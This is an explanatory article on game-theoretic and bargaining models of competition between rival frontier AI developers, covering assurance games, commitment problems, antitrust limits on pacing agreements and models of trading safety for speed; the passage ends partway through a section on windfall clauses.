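# Signalling and Commitment Between Rival AI Developers

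## Rival AI developers and the games used to describe them

Rival AI developers are the companies that train AI systems at or near the most capable level. Several of their leaders say they would slow down if their rivals did, yet the companies still compete on speed. Researchers in game theory and AI governance study why these companies struggle to make promises their rivals can rely on, and which costly actions could show that a developer means what it says.

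Two of those leaders described the difficulty in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so," according to an account from Robert Wright's newsletter reproduced in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

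In a separate session, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Hassabis that he preferred Hassabis's slower forecast for AI to his own. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, remarked that Amodei could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei answered that geopolitical adversaries, by which he meant China, were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the remaining competition would be between himself and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that they could work that out.

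Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* and *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), wrongly credit Amodei with a third remark from Davos, that slower progress "would be better for the world". The Forum's transcript and Digital Watch's transcript, *The Day After AGI* (2026), both attribute it to Hassabis. So Hassabis backed a pause on condition that everyone joined, while Amodei wished for more time and doubted that anyone could hold China to a deal.

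Besides these two companies, the leading American developers include Sam Altman's OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. China has DeepSeek and Alibaba. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) notes that Alibaba's chief executive announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The companies' relative positions change quickly. Minton Beddoes observed at Davos that Google DeepMind had seemed to lag OpenAI only a year before, and that OpenAI had since declared a "code red".

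*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the usual supposed advantages of being first: the leader can patent its discoveries or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers early. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a more immediate incentive by September 2026, when, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, both were trying to establish market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest supposed advantage depends on AI systems that build better AI systems, since the first developer to have them might gain a permanent lead. All these advantages are uncertain, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better than pioneers, because they can copy the front-runner's research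 and enter a market whose customers and rules they already know.

### The assurance game

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of actions. The payoff is a number representing how much the player wants the resulting outcome, all things considered. A company's payoff may depend mostly on profit, but it can also reflect the fear of a disaster.

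An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but care more about being together. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, even though one friend would prefer the other shop. The concept identifies which outcomes are stable but does not predict which one the friends will reach.

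In this game, two developers, A and B, each choose to slow or race. Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, whatever the rival does. Slowing can mean a full pause or pacing, which is holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

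If B slows, A gets 4 by slowing and 3 by racing, so A slows. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 2 by racing, so A races. Both slowing is therefore an equilibrium, and so is both racing, which both developers like less. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt.

A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B slowing. A's expected payoff is 4*p* from slowing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2, from racing. Slowing is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* > 2/3.

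That threshold is high. A developer that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of slowing expects a payoff of 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both slowed. B makes the same calculation about A, so A also has to worry about how much B trusts it. With more rivals, a developer needs more confidence in each one. If a single racer is enough to spoil the slowdown, a developer with three rivals who decide independently should slow only if it thinks each of them is at least about 87% likely to do so.

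### The prisoner's dilemma

Change one number. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

A now does better by racing whether B slows (5 against 4) or races (2 against 0). The earlier calculation gives the same result, since slowing would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. The same reasoning applies to B, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 4 if both had slowed. This game is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race.

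Transformer called the executives' predicament at Davos a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. That description fits the assurance game equally well. If all its rivals really had stopped, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing in order to win, while one in an assurance game would stop too. Hassabis's answer to Chang, taken at face value, fits the assurance game.

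This answer may not be sincere. A developer facing a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to give it, because doing so requires no sacrifice and might persuade a rival to ease off. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Wright made much the same point about Hassabis, whose statement was easy to make when nobody expected the other companies to agree. This problem explains the interest in costly signals, which are actions that would leave an insincere developer worse off.

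### Which game are they in?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues for the dilemma from the payoffs rather than the statements. A company that accelerates may capture the entire market if its competitors hold back, and a company that holds back becomes obsolete if they accelerate. This argument considers only competitive position and leaves out the chance that an accelerating company ruins itself along with everyone else.

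Including the risk of disaster can change the game. Suppose that in the second table any racing carries some risk of a disaster that leaves both developers with nothing. Once that risk passes one in five, racing alone is worth less than 4 and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) show a related shift. In a single round of that game, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn only 1 each, so without risk both prefer to be unsafe together and there is no dilemma. Over the whole race, two safe players expect 59 each, while two unsafe players expect 68 each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety therefore has the higher expected payoff once the maximum risk exceeds about 13%, though the unsafe action stays tempting in every round.

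Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar division in a model built for firms. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. Their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets firms adjust their speed continuously. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At middling risk, racing and pacing are both possible, and at high risk only pacing is. The dispute over which game the developers are in is therefore largely about how dangerous they believe their own work to be.

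Much of this debate has been about states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma and disputes it, arguing that racing increases the dangers and makes opponents more likely to race too. Roussel and colleagues show that one model can produce different games. In their model, two states pursue superintelligence and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If loss of control is not much worse than losing to the rival, the only equilibrium is a race, especially when the two states are level. If loss of control is worse than that, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable under some conditions. They also find a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.

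These results need adjusting before they apply to companies. A state that counts its citizens' lives may consider the harm of a catastrophe far greater than the benefit of winning. A company that cares only about profit can lose no more than it has, and Askell and colleagues point out that this cap may lead companies to give too little weight to extreme risks, which favours racing. Other differences discourage racing. A company that comes second loses market share, whereas a state might fear subordination to a foreign power, and companies in one country share a government that can fine them. Companies also need not care only about profit. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster matters to firms only through lost profit, but note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms take any of society's losses into account.

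Whether rival developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma matters because the two problems have different remedies. In the assurance game, an agreement to slow needs no policing once each side expects the other to keep it. The developers lack that trust, but they can gain it from evidence about what the rival is building, how fast, and how it ranks the outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence doesn't help, because each developer would race even if it were certain that the other would slow. A promise to slow is therefore not credible, since the developer that made it would later gain by breaking it. Bargaining theorists call this a commitment problem.

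The dilemma therefore calls for an enforcer who can change the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 on any developer that races would cut the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 3.5 and from mutual racing from 2 to 0.5. The result is an assurance game in which slowing is the better choice once *p* is above 1/2. With a penalty above 2, slowing is best whatever the rival does. By July 2026 Hassabis was proposing a combination of the two remedies. Semafor reported that he wanted an American standards body that would see new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown among the leading developers if major risks came to light. Competition law is an obstacle to private agreements between companies, though not between states. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reported that when Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for a slowdown in September 2026, Amodei argued that the companies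 would need at least a waiver from competition law.

### Conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all at OpenAI when they wrote, worked out what makes cooperation more likely whichever game the developers are in. By cooperation they mean keeping up an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and companies that do so can still compete hard on research. Let *a* be a developer's payoff when both cooperate, *b* when it cooperates alone, *c* when it defects alone and *d* when both defect. It should cooperate if

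*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Each of their five conditions moves one term of this inequality. High trust raises *p*, and a company can build it by being open about its intentions and conduct, which gives rivals grounds to expect cooperation. Shared upside raises *a*, as when customers pay more for AI systems they know to be safe. Low exposure raises *b*, as the latecomer's advantages do, because a developer that can copy the front-runner loses less by having held back alone. Low advantage lowers *c*, as when courts make a company pay for the harm its rushed product does. Shared downside lowers *d*, and the extreme case is the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's models, which wipes out every firm's profits at once.

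With the numbers in the assurance table, a favourable one-point change in any of the four payoffs lowers the trust a developer needs before slowing from 2/3 to 1/2. In the dilemma, no one-point change makes slowing the better choice at any level of trust. Only a change in the gap between *a* and *c* can turn the dilemma into an assurance game, so a policy that only reduces the loss to a developer who slows alone will not do it. Product liability or a market that pays well for safety might.

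Evidence from other industries suggests that outside pressure can shift these payoffs. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not strip out safety testing. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of failure. They also compare two self-regulation schemes in the United States, the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Observers generally rate the nuclear scheme higher, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

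The payoff tables show a single choice, but developers choose again with every model. Repetition generally helps cooperation, because a developer that expects retaliation gains less by defecting today. This can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma resemble an assurance game. But Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress would bring developers back towards a single decisive round. They also doubt that cooperation is as easy to recognise as the tables imply. Spending on safety comes in degrees, and a company can fall short without meaning to. If an agreement doesn't clearly define a breach, a rival may not know when to respond.

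## Bargaining models and the commitment problem

The payoff tables above give each developer only two moves, but real rivals can also bargain. They could agree to slow down and divide what they would otherwise compete for. In both tables, the developers' combined payoff is 8 if both slow down and only 4 if both race, so a bargain would leave them more to share.

Political scientists have developed a theory of such bargains for states, with war in the place of racing. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when war is costly and both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it produces, saving the lives and money. Each side's expectation of gaining by fighting does not explain war, because a settlement could have given each the same expected gain without the destruction.

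### The bargaining range

The same puzzle arises for two developers, A and B, competing for a prize worth 100. If they race, A wins with probability 0.6, and racing costs each of them 15 in rushed spending and exposure to accidents. A's expected payoff from racing is 60 − 15 = 45, and B's is 40 − 15 = 25. A will therefore accept any deal that gives it at least 45, and B will accept any deal that leaves it at least 25, so A can get up to 75. Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is better for both developers than racing.

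Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If the whole prize counts as 1, the range runs from *p* − *c* to *p* + *k*, where *p* is A's chance of winning, *c* is A's cost of racing and *k* is B's. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever racing costs anything. Changing *p* moves the range without narrowing it. If *p* were 0.8 and each side's cost were 0.15, the range would run from 0.65 to 0.95, so a lopsided race doesn't by itself rule out a deal. Higher costs widen the range, so developers who agree that racing is dangerous have more room to bargain.

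Fearon assumes that neither side prefers a 50% chance of the whole prize to a guaranteed half, and he doubts that many national leaders have ever preferred that gamble. This assumption is less plausible for companies, because investors who hold shares in many start-ups may want each of them to gamble. He also assumes that the sides can split the prize in any proportion, and that there is one true probability of winning, even if their estimates differ.

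### Private information

Estimates can differ enough to eliminate the bargaining range. Suppose A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.8. A still wants at least 45 and B now wants at least 65, which together exceed the prize of 100. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 1.3.

A developer may also misjudge its rival's cost of racing. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be 0 or 30, only B knows which, and A makes a single final demand. Asking for 60 is safe, because B will accept that even if its cost is 0. Asking for 90 succeeds only if B's cost is 30, and otherwise leads to a race worth 45 to A. Asking for 90 yields A more on average (67.5), so A does that, and the two developers race half the time, even though there was a deal both would have preferred to racing in either case.

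Ignorance can't be the whole explanation, since B could tell A the truth. Fearon argues that B has a motive to misrepresent its costs. If A asked for less from a rival that claimed to have no costs, B would make that claim whether or not it was true, so A ignores it. Fearon proves that, in his version of the game, cheap talk changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, so long as A does not choose its demand at random.

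Proving one's strength can also reduce it. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan's leaders knew far better than Russia's how well the Japanese army could fight, and the Russians refused to compromise partly because they underestimated it. But if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it would have made victory less likely. A developer with an unreleased breakthrough may have the same problem, because evidence that would convince a rival might also reveal the method. In a 1997 paper, Fearon returned to the question of which signals a rival can believe.

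### Indivisible stakes

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate. Developers who expect the first superintelligence to capture the whole market might also see their prize as indivisible.

Fearon thought indivisibility a weak explanation for war, because the sides can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate explanation. In the example, A and B could hold a lottery that gives A the entire prize with probability 0.6. A would expect 60 instead of 45, and B would expect 40 instead of 25. The lottery would suit even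 developers who like to gamble, since it offers the same odds as a race without the losses.

The difficulty is that the loser of the draw may prefer to race anyway. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. A winner-take-all market therefore explains a race only if the developers also can't hold each other to a deal, which is the commitment problem.

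### Shifting power

A commitment problem can cause conflict even between sides that know everything about each other. Fearon's main example is preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but it would have had little reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. In Fearon's analysis, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

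Suppose A and B agree to slow down, which lets B catch up and lowers A's chance of winning any later race from 0.6 to 0.2. B could then expect 80 − 15 = 65 from racing and would refuse any terms that left A more than 35. B can promise A 50 today, but both know that B would later gain by breaking the promise. Racing now is worth 45 to A, which is more than the 35 A could get later, so A races now. Together they get 70 instead of the 100 they could have shared.

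If A's chance falls only to 0.4, the deal still holds. B could later expect 45 from racing, so it would leave A up to 55. B's promise to leave A 50 is now credible, and it is better for A than racing.

The break-even point is a later chance of 0.3. In general, if A's chance falls from *p* to *q*, racing now gives A *p* − *c*, while the most that B can credibly leave A later is *q* + *k*. A races if

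*p* − *q* > *c* + *k*.

In words, the deal fails when the shift in power exceeds the total cost of racing. Powell derives a general version for two sides dividing a stream of benefits over time. Let *M* be what the rising side can secure by fighting now, *M*′ what it could secure by fighting in the next period, *N* what the declining side can secure now, and *V* the value of everything there is to divide. With *δ* as the weight that both sides give to the next period relative to this one, bargaining breaks down if

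*δM*′ − *M* > *V* − (*M* + *N*).

The left-hand side is the rising party's gain in power, and the right-hand side is what fighting would waste. The example fits this form if there is no discounting. If A's chance falls to 0.2, B's secure payoff rises by 40, which is more than the 30 that racing wastes. If A's chance falls only to 0.4, B's secure payoff rises by 20, which is less than racing wastes.

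The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. The rising side can compensate the declining side out of the benefits that arrive during a ten-year shift, but if the shift takes only a few months, there may be few benefits to share.

The rising side can also save a deal by limiting its own advantage. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. B could give A enough computing power or research to keep A's later chance of winning above 0.3. B could also pay A 10 from other funds, which would leave B with 55 instead of the 25 it expects from an immediate race. But A might take the money and race anyway, so B would have to pay in stages for as long as A kept to the slowdown.

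The declining side can also be the one that is already behind. Suppose A will soon automate much of its research, which would raise its chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.95. A could then expect 80 from racing, so it would leave B no more than 20 in any deal. B can expect 25 from racing immediately, so it races before A automates.

Slowing can also shift power by giving the rival an opportunity to cheat. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Powell shows that the same condition covers this case, because a state that bargains instead of attacking lets its rival strike first. A developer could similarly sprint in secret during an agreed slowdown. If a head start adds *h* to the cheater's chance of winning, A needs at least 45 + 100*h* to keep its word, and B will leave A at most 75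 − 100*h*. No split satisfies both if *h* exceeds 0.15.

Monitoring can help with secret sprints, because early detection shortens the head start. It helps much less when one developer would gain ground while openly keeping to the agreement. Better information can even make conflict more likely. Powell argues that Britain moved towards war in 1939 as it became more certain of Hitler's aims and learned that it would rather fight him than satisfy him. An inspection that revealed how quickly a rival was catching up could similarly push a developer towards conflict.

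### From states to firms

The puzzle extends beyond states. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, likens it to an older paradox about strikes, which cost both employers and workers. Fearon draws a parallel with lawsuits that the parties could have settled before trial. Companies that race when they could have made a deal also fit this kind of theory.

Racing is less like war in how long its results last. Powell's condition assumes that fighting locks in an expected share of the future benefits, as conquering a country might. Releasing the best model currently available locks in little, because latecomers have advantages. A developer that loses ground during a slowdown may therefore be able to recover it, which weakens the case for racing now.

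AI that speeds up AI research could make the comparison with war much closer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one. A few months of slowing could then shift the odds by more than the cost of racing. An agreement to limit AI-run research would address this directly, because it would slow the shift in power along with the race, but it would work only if developers could check that their rivals were complying.

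Companies may be worse placed than states on the other side of the inequality, the cost of racing, because only the costs that a developer expects to bear itself count towards the bargaining range. If A and B each ignored harm to outsiders and put their own cost at 5 instead of 15, the range would shrink to between 55 and 65, and any shift in power above 0.1 would destroy the deal. If each put its cost at 25, a deal could survive a shift of up to 0.5. Product liability would therefore also help by widening the range.

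Companies in the same country have one large advantage over states, which is that they share courts and a government. Fearon's commitment problems arise because no authority above states enforces their agreements. In the example where A's chance falls to 0.2, a contract with a penalty of 15 would be just enough to hold B to its promise of 50. The court would have to be able to tell when B had broken the contract, which may be difficult if the terms concern research inside the company. The penalty would also have to grow with the prize. Patell and Guest, writing about promises between states, warn that sums that look very large today might seem trivial after AI-driven economic growth, and the same could happen to damages fixed in a contract.

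Developers also have two options that states rarely have. They could merge, which would leave no rival to break the promise, or they could take shares in each other, so that each would gain from the other's success.

These remedies are weaker across national borders. An American court has little power over DeepSeek or Alibaba, so a slowdown that included them would face much of the same commitment problem that states do. Patell and Guest also doubt that anyone can cleanly separate companies from governments. The American government has made awards with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI, and Chinese military researchers have treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power. A bargain between companies may therefore depend on whether their governments see it as a concession to an adversary.

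Most of these models treat each side as a single actor, which is a simplification for both states and companies. Powell shows how a faction in power might choose war over a settlement that would benefit the country as a whole but reduce the faction's chance of staying in office. A chief executive who expects the board or investors to remove anyone who slows down has a similar incentive to reject a deal that might benefit the company.

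### Competition law

Unlike a deal between states to avoid a war, which usually benefits other people too, a deal between companies to avoid competing may deny their customers lower prices and better products. Some of what counts as waste in the bargaining model is therefore a benefit to the public when the rivals are companies, which is why governments restrict agreements between competitors.

In the United States, the main restriction is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But courts condemn some kinds of agreement without considering the justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a court could treat a joint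 pause as one. Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

Felstead applies competition law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others pause work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because they have not agreed to anything. The risk is much higher under a formal agreement, and in between if each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor. Terms such as notification, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective and could solve the commitment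 problem, but Felstead's main worry is that they also help to prove that an agreement exists.

Amodei called some forms of coordination on pace "legally challenging" and said they would require government support. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* quotes a footnote in which he specified government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

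Altman and Amodei could both be right, because safety talks and an agreement on pace raise different legal questions. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing reports of incidents and model vulnerabilities to sharing cyber-threat information, which American antitrust agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to cause problems if properly designed. Talks about training investment, release dates or the pace of development are closer to an agreement to limit output. Altman's position is sound for safety reports, but a binding agreement on pace would be much safer legally with the government support that Amodei requested.

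In an assurance game (or stag hunt), permission to talk freely might be nearly enough for rival developers to cooperate. Fearon thought it far-fetched that a small number of states would fail to cooperate in such a game if coordination were their only problem. But talking won't make a deal hold if slowing down would shift power by more than the losses from racing.

Current and former American antitrust enforcers have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said companies seeking both new regulation and an exemption were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. Mondaq reported that Lina Khan, his predecessor, considered existing law sufficient, and that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine collaboration on safety needed no exemption because the law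 didn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

Other critics object to who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests shouldn't write them behind a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse, though they also propose a structure for safety talks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would favour Anthropic and other large incumbents over newcomers. A request for an exemption doesn't show whether these suspicions are fair, because a cartel would have good reason to make the same request and cite the same dangers. The scope of the request matters more. Amodei wrote of a narrow waiver for certain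 safety conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to pursue a coordinated slowdown.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department states in advance how it views a particular plan. One respondent noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the *Professional Engineers* case, doubted that agencies or courts could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition.

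Guidance would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, a class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents and relies on press reports and the executives' public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark about needing a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. Whatever its merits, the case gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against publicly answering a rival's offer to slow down.

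An American waiver would not solve the problem abroad either. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, notes that there is nobody in Europe to ask for an equivalent, and Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests that the EU's top antitrust enforcer sees competition as protection against AI's dangers.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a statute requiring developers to stop when their models cross specified danger thresholds. Developers that paused to comply with it would not be conspiring. The statute would also ease the commitment problem, because a developer that gained power during a slowdown would still have to obey. Amodei has said that regulation covering every leading American developer would be the most effective method of pacing, since it would include those unwilling to cooperate voluntarily. But Ferguson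 is also suspicious of such regulation, and in June 2026 Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass it.

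## One-shot models of how much safety developers trade for speed

The bargaining examples treat the danger of racing as fixed. In practice a developer can choose how much danger to accept, because precautions take time and money that could go into getting ahead. Several models cover this choice, and in each the developers choose once, without first seeing what their rivals have chosen.

Most later authors have started from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). Each developer in the model has a capability *c*, which measures how quickly it could build the first very powerful AI if it took no precautions. It also chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Since precautions slow it down, its score is *c* − *s*, and the developer with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s*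 and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The parameter *e* is called enmity, though it needn't involve any hostility. In a winner-take-all market, a company that cares only about profit has an enmity of 1, because a rival's success and a disaster both leave it with nothing. If the runner-up could still earn 40% of what the winner earns, enmity would be 0.6.

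### The winner's safety level

Suppose that two developers know each other's capabilities, and that A leads B by *Δ*. If A chooses safety *s*, B can win only with a safety level below *s* − *Δ*. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − *Δ* to B, while letting A win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. B prefers to overtake if

*s* − *Δ* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which means *s* > *Δ*/*e*.

The highest safety level A can choose without losing is therefore *Δ*/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least *e*. In equilibrium B takes just enough risk to match A's score, so if A were any more careful, it would lose to a less careful rival.

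With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, A chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If A tried 0.6 instead, B could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be better for B than the payoff of 0.3 it would get by letting A win. A lead of 0.5 would remove the danger. If the developers were level, neither would take any precautions and disaster would be certain, although both would do better if they were both careful. That extreme result depends on the assumption that the slightest advantage decides the race.

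### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions. They draw each developer's capability at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, with every value equally likely. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a developer's score, so capability matters more than skipping precautions when *μ* is high.

In the no-information condition, developers don't know even their own capability. Cutting safety by a small amount *x* raises a developer's chance of winning by *x*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. With two developers, the cut also adds *x* to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the developer would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/2*e*. If each developer knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*). In both cases safety stops at 1. Averaging over all possible capabilities,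 the authors' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Developers | Enmity | *μ* | No information | Each knows its own capability | All know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Ignorance is never worse than the alternatives. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought it was also close to reality, because developers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies can now compare their released models on public benchmarks, which moves them towards the last column, although they still can't see each other's unreleased models.

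In the first row, knowing the rival's capability raises the danger from 33% to 42%. A developer that knows only its own capability takes large risks when that capability is low, so the winner is reckless only if both developers are weak. When both capabilities are public, even strong developers cut their precautions if they are closely matched, and a close match is more likely than two weak developers.

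The second row is an exception, because there a developer that can see it has a lead of 0.5 chooses to be completely safe. A developer that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of at most 0.67, even at maximum capability.

These results complicate the case for transparency. In the assurance game, evidence about how a rival ranks the outcomes can build trust. The developers in this model already know each other's payoffs and learn instead how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues add that keeping capabilities secret could damage trust and make agreements harder to reach.

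The danger of public knowledge also depends on how much luck is involved. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace the rule that the highest score always wins. If *k* is a developer's score and *j* its rival's, its chance of winning is

e^(*mk*) / (e^(*mk*) + e^(*mj*)),

where e is the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time if *m* is 5 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's.

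In the main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if *m* is above about 6. When *m* is lower, the race is less decisive, and cutting corners adds less to a developer's chance of winning. Developers that know they are close then have much less reason to cut corners, while those that know they are far apart compete less anyway.

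Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States believed it was far behind and hurried to build its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. Information had the opposite effect when the public launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, revealed a close rival and started the space race. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose both cases to illustrate their model, so neither is an independent test of it.

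The formula suits companies as well as states, and economists already use similar ones for innovation races between firms. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat capability as fixed, arguing that a race is too short for a state to expand its budget much. This assumption fits companies less well. A company that shows it is ahead can attract investors and researchers within months, so disclosure could widen the lead it reveals. For companies, decisiveness would be low if customers switched easily to a better model, and high if AI-run research turned a small lead into a large one.

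### Sharing the winner's profits

Lower enmity makes every version of this race safer, or at least no more dangerous. One way to reduce it is a windfall clause, under which developers promise to donate part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI more fairly. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds it to Armstrong's model and finds that it could also make the race safer, because developers gain less from winning if they must give much of the prize away.

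Let *t* be the share of the prize that developers pledge, and let *d* measure how much they dislike the donation, from 0 if it is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The clause reduces enmity from *e* to

*e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*).

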